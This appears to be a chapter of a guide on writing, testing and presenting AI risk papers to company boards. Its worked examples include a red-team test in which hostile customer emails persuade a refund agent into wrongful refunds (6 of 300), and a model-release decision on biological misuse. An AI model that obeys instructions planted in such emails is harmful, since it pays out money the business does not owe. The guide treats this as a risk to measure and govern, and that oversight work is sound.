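The selection of findings for the committee needs checking. Suppose the insurer sends 8 of its 46 findings to the committee and lists the other 38 by title. Each quarter, the chair picks three of those titles at random and reads the full reports, so the staff who choose the findings won't know in advance which ones the chair will read. If five of the 38 should have gone to the committee, the chair has about a 35% chance of finding at least one of them. If the numbers stay the same each quarter, the chance rises to about 82% over four quarters.

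## Writing and testing the board paper

Two pages is a good limit for a board paper on one decision. The test logs and the red team's full report can go in an appendix, where a director who doubts a number can check it.

### The order of a two-page paper

The first page covers the risk, and the second covers what to do about it. The paper has nine parts:

1. The decision, the recommendation and the deadline. Directors read the rest differently once they know what they are voting on, and someone who stops after three lines can still follow the discussion.
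2. What could happen, and to whom. A probability means little until the reader knows which event it refers to.
3. How likely it is, with a range and the testers' confidence. The wording scheme for AI findings works here.
4. What the testers tried and what they didn't. This belongs right below the number, so that the two stay together.
5. The safeguards in place and the evidence that they work. Staff often describe a safeguard by its purpose, so the writer should say who last tested it and how much it stopped.
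6. The options, each with its cost, delay and remaining risk. One of them is always to carry on as before, since that is what happens if the board can't agree.
7. Disagreement among the experts. It comes after the options because two people can agree about a risk and still want different remedies.
8. What would reverse the recommendation. Directors then know which news to watch for, and the authors have committed themselves before it arrives.
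9. Who takes the next step, and by when. The company secretary can copy this line straight into the minutes.

A one-word label can show how good the evidence is for each safeguard or assumption. Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, proposes six grades: documented, tested, inferred, asserted, contradicted and unknown. A payment check would be "tested" if staff had tried to defeat it, but "asserted" if the supplier had merely called it effective. Janssen considers "asserted" evidence too weak to base a decision on. The grades describe evidence, not probability, and Janssen says they still need to be tried out on real boards. The scheme also sensibly allows managers to correct factual errors in the findings but not to soften or delete them.

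### The refund agent, before and after

The furniture shop's red team has found that 6 of 300 hostile emails got a wrongful refund out of the AI agent. Engineers have not yet changed the agent. A poor paper might read:

> **Refund agent: AI security update**
>
> The refund agent continues to deliver strong efficiency gains. Red-team testing this quarter was extensive, and the agent resisted 98% of attacks. The remaining exposure is MEDIUM (amber). A payment check provides further protection. Losses could reach $40,000 a year, which is small compared with total refunds. Management is considering several enhancements, including a better payment check. It is confident that controls are robust and will continue to monitor the position. The board may wish to note this update.

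Most of this is true, and a director could read it twice without finding anything to vote on. This version uses the same test:

> **Refund agent: should we buy a better payment check?** We ask the board to approve a better payment check on 12 March, at $15,000 a year. Each month we wait lets through about $1,700 in refunds that the new check should stop. The risk is that someone persuades the agent by email to refund money we don't owe, on average $4,000, and the shop bears the loss. We expect about 10 wrongful refunds in the next 12 months, costing $40,000. The number could be anywhere from 3 to 100 ($10,000 to $400,000), because we don't know how many hostile emails the agent receives. Our confidence is low because the figure we used, 2,000 a year, is the fraud team's guess. We sent the agent 300 hostile emails with the payment check switched off, and 6 worked. The current check stops about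 three in four wrongful refunds (range 50% to 90%), but this estimate comes from a small audit of past refunds, not from an attack on the check. We have not tested whether emails that fool the agent also get past the check more easily. If the check missed 60% of them, losses would be about $96,000 a year. The agent has no daily refund limit.

| Option | Yearly cost | Delay before it works | Expected losses a year | Cost plus losses |
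|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Keep the current check | $0 | None | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| B. Buy the better check (our recommendation) | $15,000 | Four weeks | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| C. Keep the current check and have staff approve every refund | $55,000 | Two weeks | $4,000, if staff catch 9 in 10 of the wrongful refunds that reach them | $59,000 |

> **Disagreement.** The head of fraud expects 10,000 hostile emails a year once word spreads, and prefers option C. The head of customer service expects about 2,000, and objects that option C would delay honest customers' refunds by two days. **What would change our recommendation.** We will count hostile emails throughout April. Option A is cheapest if there are fewer than about 125, and option C is cheapest if there are more than about 420. **Next step.** Ruth Dunn, head of payments, will install the check by 9 April and report the email count to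 the board on 7 May.

These are the main changes:

| Poor version | Better version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "The board may wish to note this update" | A vote on 12 March | The directors know what they have to do, and what waiting costs. |
| "Resisted 98% of attacks" | 6 of 300 emails worked, with the check off | The 98% sounds reassuring, and it leaves out the number of attempts and the test conditions. |
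| "Losses could reach $40,000" | About $40,000, with a range up to $400,000 | The poor version presents the middle estimate as the worst case. |
| "MEDIUM (amber)" | No rating | No action depends on the rating. |
| "A further layer of protection" | Stops about three in four, according to a small audit | A director can see how much the check helps and how weak the evidence is. |
| "Several enhancements" | Three options with prices | The board can compare them. |
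| "Management is confident" | Low confidence, and two named managers who disagree | The poor version hides a dispute about the most important number. |

The better version also leaves out the agent's efficiency gains, because the agent keeps working under all three options. If one option were to switch it off, the paper would need to give the agent's benefits in dollars.

The recommendation depends almost entirely on how many hostile emails arrive each year. The better check pays for itself above 1,500. Staff approval would cut the average loss per email further, from $10 to $2, so it becomes cheaper than the better check above 5,000. The two managers agree about the test and differ only about the number of emails, so counting them for a month could settle the argument.

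Option C also has a weakness, since nobody has measured how many wrongful refunds staff would catch. If they caught only half, option C would cost $40,000 a year more than option B, however many emails arrived. Before the board seriously considers option C, the red team could mix its six successful emails with ordinary refund requests and count how many of the six the staff approve.

### A paper on releasing an AI model

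Expected losses don't help an AI developer decide whether to release a model that may help people make biological weapons, because nobody can put a sound number on the probability. The paper can instead compare a test result with a threshold, grade the evidence, and leave a margin of safety for what the test missed. A half-page version, with invented numbers, could read:

> **Decision.** On 3 June, we ask the board to hold back general release and allow access only for vetted customers, once outsiders have tested our vetting. **What could happen.** Someone with basic laboratory training could use the model to make a known biological weapon, which could kill thousands. We have no basis for giving odds. **Threshold and margin.** Our policy requires stronger safeguards if the model enables 15 more novices in every 100 to complete a harmless stand-in for dangerous laboratory work. In January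 the board set a stricter limit of 10 for general release, to allow for what a trial might miss. The whole range of the result must be below that limit. **Result.** With the model, 8 of 50 novices completed the work, compared with 5 of 50 without it. That is 6 more in every 100, but the range runs from 8 fewer to 20 more. **Strength of evidence.** We tested novices working for two weeks and inferred the risk for longer projects. We don't know the risk from people who combine the model with specialist software. We assert that our customer vetting works, but nobody has tried to get past it. **Disagreement.** One of our three outside biologists would withhold the model from everyone. **What would change this.** We would support general release if new safeguards brought the whole range below 10. If a false customer gets through the vetting test, we will release to nobody. **Next step.** The head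 of safeguards will report the vetting results by 24 June.

A summary that gave only the 6 would suggest the model had passed, since 6 is below both the limit and the threshold. The range shows that the trial was too small to establish this. If the completion rates stayed the same, the developer would need about 540 people in each group to bring the top of the range below 10. Few companies could run such a trial before a launch, so paying for better safeguards and testing those may be more useful to the board.

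The board should set the margin before it sees the results, or it can choose one that the model happens to pass. Choosing the size takes judgement, but the developer can help by repeating an old trial with newer software around the same model. If the result rises by 4 percentage points, a margin of 5 is probably too small, because the margin also has to allow for novices' limited time and skill. It should be even larger if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because the developer can't take them back.

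### Which graphics suit a board

#### Icon arrays

An icon array is a grid of small figures, often 100, with the affected ones in a different colour. Most research on them is about patients. According to *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array*, people often understand and remember risks better from arrays than from text alone, though one clinical study found that adding an array made participants worse at recalling the exact numbers soon afterwards.

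The case for choosing arrays over bar charts is weaker. In a randomised online survey, *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, people most often read the risk correctly from an array of 100 human figures. But *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* cites a survey in which people on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, understood bar charts better.

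An array should show the unaffected people too. Ancker, Benda and colleagues, in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, found that showing only the affected people, or writing the risk as "1 in X", changes how likely it seems. Arrays suit a single chance of moderate size, such as the 33 in 100 chance that the insurer's agent will leak a file. They work poorly for a 1 in 10,000 chance and are clumsy for showing that the 33 could be anything from 7 to 90.

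#### Range bars

A range bar is a line from the lowest plausible value to the highest, with a dot at the best estimate. The writer can add a mark for the board's limit. For the refund paper, three bars would show the yearly cost plus losses for between 500 and 20,000 hostile emails:

| Option | Low end | Dot | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Keep the current check | $10,000 | $40,000 | $400,000 |
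| B. Buy the better check | $20,000 | $35,000 | $215,000 |
| C. Have staff approve every refund | $56,000 | $59,000 | $95,000 |

Option C's dot marks the highest cost, but its bar is by far the shortest. A board that could not afford a $200,000 surprise might reasonably choose it, which is hard to see from the best estimates alone. This graphic suits a decision paper best of the three kinds, though that judgement rests more on what the directors need to compare than on experiments with boards. The experiments on trust suggest that showing a range does little to reduce readers' trust.

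Charts in board papers rarely show how much of a result might be due to chance. *Considering chance in quality and safety performance measures* examined 1,488 charts in the board papers of 30 English hospital organisations and found that only 88 (6%) did so. Of those, 16 used error bars, which show a range around each value.

#### Colour-coded dashboards

Many boards instead get a dashboard that marks each measure red, amber or green against a target. *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality* (Brown, 2019) studied eight Australian public hospitals. All five boards with a summary table of measures used traffic-light colours. Many of Brown's interviewees worried about unrealistic targets setting off warnings, and one pointed out that an apparent decline could be ordinary variation.

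The refund agent shows how often this can happen. Suppose the red team sends 300 new hostile emails every month, the true success rate stays at 2%, and the dashboard turns red above six successes. The dashboard will be red in about 39% of months even though nothing has changed. Managers will have to explain those months and may claim credit for the rest.

A control chart reduces this problem. It plots results over time between two lines that mark how far the results normally vary by chance. With the usual formula, the upper line for the refund agent would be at about 13 successes, so the red team would look for a special cause only at 14 or more. *The use of control charts by laypeople and hospital decision-makers* (Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev, 2017) reports two experiments in which the lines helped people spot unusual results. They helped much less with harder questions, such as whether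 to investigate, so the board paper still has to recommend what to do.

Hospital boards can get used to these charts, though it is unclear how much training helps. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* (Kudrna, Bird and colleagues, 2022) found that control charts rose from 7% to 21% of all charts in the board papers of ten hospitals after short courses, while the share barely changed at ten similar hospitals. But *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention* (Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial, found that their use rose by about 30 percentage points whether or not a hospital had received the training. Neither study measured whether boards made better decisions.

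A control chart also doesn't show whether a normal result is acceptable. A steady rate of six wrongful refunds in every 300 attempts may still cost too much. The English training programme therefore gives each measure two symbols, one for whether it is really changing and one for whether it reliably meets its target. A quarterly AI update could do the same, but the range bar is enough for a single decision.

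### The mental-models method

Authors are poor judges of their own papers because they already know what they meant. In *Our Mental Models Approach* (2001), M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman complain that people who write about risk usually send drafts to staff or expert committees for approval, when they should test them on people like the eventual readers. Their mental models approach is a method for doing this. A mental model is a person's own idea of how something works, and it may be wrong in ways an expert would never think to correct.

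The furniture shop could apply the method in five steps:

1. Specialists draw what they know as an influence diagram, in which arrows connect each factor to the things it affects. For the refund agent, arrows would run from the number of hostile emails to the number that fool the agent, then to the refunds that get past the payment check, and finally to the loss.
2. An interviewer asks a few directors open questions, such as "How do you think the refund agent could lose us money?", and compares the answers with the diagram. The interviewer doesn't mention the payment check until a director does, since the question itself would teach them about it.
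3. A questionnaire shows how common each belief is. A shop with nine directors can simply ask all of them.
4. The authors write a draft that fills the most important gaps and corrects the most harmful mistakes. They leave out what directors already know.
5. The authors test the draft on readers, revise it and test it again.

The interviews matter because people's mistakes are hard to guess. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff describe a study of radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses, in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Issues in Science and Technology). People assumed that radon contaminated a home for years, like toxic waste, although householders can easily fix the problem. More statistics about radon would not have corrected that belief. A director might make the opposite mistake about an AI agent and assume that a repaired weakness stays repaired.

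The evidence for the method is encouraging but limited. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review of research up to February 2014, found more than 100 papers that used the method, but only 12 described writing a communication and testing it. All 12 reported some benefit, usually that readers knew more. Only five reported assigning readers at random, and only four tested the communication on its intended readers. Researchers also tended to write both the communication and the questions about it, which favours their own work.

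One of the 12 studies avoided that last problem by comparing a video about sexual health with a book containing the same information. Viewers of the video didn't learn significantly more, but people in the comparison group were twice as likely to have an infection diagnosed later. A test of knowledge alone would not have shown this difference. The equivalent test of a board paper checks which option readers would choose as well as what they remember.

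### A check with two readers

The full method is worth the effort for a quarterly report that a company will use for years, but it takes too long for a paper due in a few days. Testing a paper like that on two people outside the team is enough to find the worst problems. They should be as much like the directors as possible, so a finance manager from another department is a better choice than a security engineer.

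Each test reader goes through the paper separately, saying aloud whatever comes to mind, while the author listens without explaining anything. After ten minutes the author takes the paper away and asks what the board should do, according to the paper, and how likely the harm is. The author writes down the answers word for word.

Asking readers what they know after reading the paper is more reliable than asking whether they understood it. *Communicating Risks and Benefits* (2011), a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), notes that people judge their own knowledge poorly and often give the answer they think the questioner wants.

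For the refund paper, good answers would be "approve a better payment check" and "about ten wrongful refunds a year, though it could be far more". A reader who answers "2%" has remembered the attack success rate instead of the risk. One who answers "low" has probably mistaken the testers' confidence for the likelihood, which is easy to do when the paper says "Our confidence is low". The author could change that sentence to "We are not at all sure of this figure" and test the paper on two new readers, since the first two now know the answer.

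The paper may still be unclear even if two test readers answer well. If 30% of directors would misread a sentence, a test with two readers has only a 51% chance of revealing the problem (1 − 0.7²), while a test with five has an 83% chance. The FDA guide still says that any evaluation is better than none, provided that people understand its limits.

### Scenario exercises for directors

Directors can practise too. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025) describes a company that put its non-technical directors through a simulated crisis over an AI discrimination lawsuit. Independent experts ran the session, and the directors had to work out the risks and decide how to respond. By this account, the exercise revealed gaps in the company's processes and places where the board could improve its oversight.

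That is one favourable account, with no measurement of whether the directors made better decisions afterwards. The FDA guide's warning about relying on intuition also applies here, because a dramatic exercise can feel useful without changing anything. An exercise is still an easy way to find practical gaps, such as nobody having the risk committee chair's mobile number.

The shop could run this kind of exercise in half an hour. The directors read the refund paper and vote. The chair then hands out a note dated 7 May, reporting that 510 hostile emails arrived in April and that two wrongful refunds went to the same bank account. According to the paper, option C becomes cheapest above about 420 emails a month, so the directors should at least discuss it. If nobody refers back to that threshold, either the paper makes it too hard to find or the board isn't used to having one. The two refunds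 also raise the question of whether anyone has the authority to switch off refunds that afternoon.

Someone outside the refund team should write the scenario, because a team that writes its own will probably choose a crisis it can handle. Sandlin and colleagues warn against "circular governance", in which the people being overseen set the terms of their oversight.

An exercise can also test the paper. Janssen suggests having boards consider the same AI strategy with and without the red team's material and comparing what they notice. The shop could give half its directors the poor version of the refund paper and half the better one, then ask each to write down a vote and the largest loss they would expect in a year. Nine directors are too few for a statistically reliable result, but if four of them wrote "$40,000", the author would know which sentence had misled them.

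### Ten questions for any AI risk paper

A director doesn't need technical training to ask any of these questions. The third column gives a follow-up to each.

| Question | What a weak answer sounds like | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| What do you want us to decide today? | "We just wanted to keep the board informed." | At what point would you ask us for a decision? |
| Whom could this harm, and how badly? | "There could be some reputational impact." | How many people, and could anyone undo it? |
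| Out of how many attempts? | "We've only seen a handful of cases." | In how many of those attempts could it have happened at all? |
| Which number here are you least sure of? | "We're comfortable with all of them." | If it were ten times higher, would you still recommend this? |
| What didn't you test? | "The testing was very thorough." | What can the system do that nobody has attacked since the last model update? |
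| How do you know this safeguard works? | "It's part of our standard controls." | When did someone last send it something it should block? |
| What would it cost to take this power away from the system? | "That would defeat the purpose of the product." | Which customers would notice, and what would they lose? |
| Who disagrees with you? | "The whole team is aligned." | Can we hear from the person who ran the test? |
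| What result would change your recommendation? | "We'll keep a close eye on it." | Which number, and by what date? |
| Who will tell us whether this worked? | "The working group is taking it forward." | Whose name should we put in the minutes? |
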